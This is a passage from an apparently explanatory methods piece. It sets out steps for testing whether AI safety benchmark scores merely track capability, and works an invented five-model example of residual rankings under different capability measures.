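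2. Keep only the models that have a value for every covariate, and use this same set throughout. List the models that drop out, and repeat the analysis on the full set with the covariate that covers it, so that readers can see the effect of dropping them.
3. Run the capability tests under one protocol, at the same reasoning effort as the safety benchmark.
4. Report the safety score's correlation with each covariate, with intervals, along with the correlations between the covariates.
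5. Report the spread of the safety scores too. In the discussion of that post, adamk agreed that a benchmark whose scores hardly vary is less open to safetywashing even if its correlation with capability is high.
6. Compute the residuals separately for each covariate, rank the models on each set, and print the ranks next to one another and next to the raw ranks.
7. Repeat the ranking with each developer left out in turn.

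To illustrate the sixth step, suppose the five invented models from the beginning also have arena ratings of 1200, 1240, 1300, 1320 and 1340. Regressing the safety scores on these ratings gives a slope of 0.235 safety points per rating point and residuals of +0.8, +1.4, −7.7, +2.6 and +2.9 for A to E.

| Model | Raw safety rank | Rank adjusted for benchmark | Rank adjusted for compute | Rank adjusted for arena rating | Range of adjusted ranks |
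|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3–4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2–3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1–4 |

The benchmark and the arena rating rank the five models in the same order and have a Pearson correlation of 0.98. But E ranks fourth on safety after adjustment for the benchmark and first after adjustment for the arena rating, and the two adjusted rankings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.4. The arena rating puts E closer to D than the benchmark does, so it predicts a lower safety score for E. Because capability predicts nearly all the variation in these safety scores, that small change reorders the residuals.

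With such a table, the analyst can report that, under every measure in the table, C is less safe than its capability predicts and D is among the top two. E's rank depends on the measure, so the analyst should give it as a range. Agreement between the columns is weaker evidence if all the capability measures leave out the same skill, so for a safety test of agents, at least one column should come from a capability test that involves using tools.
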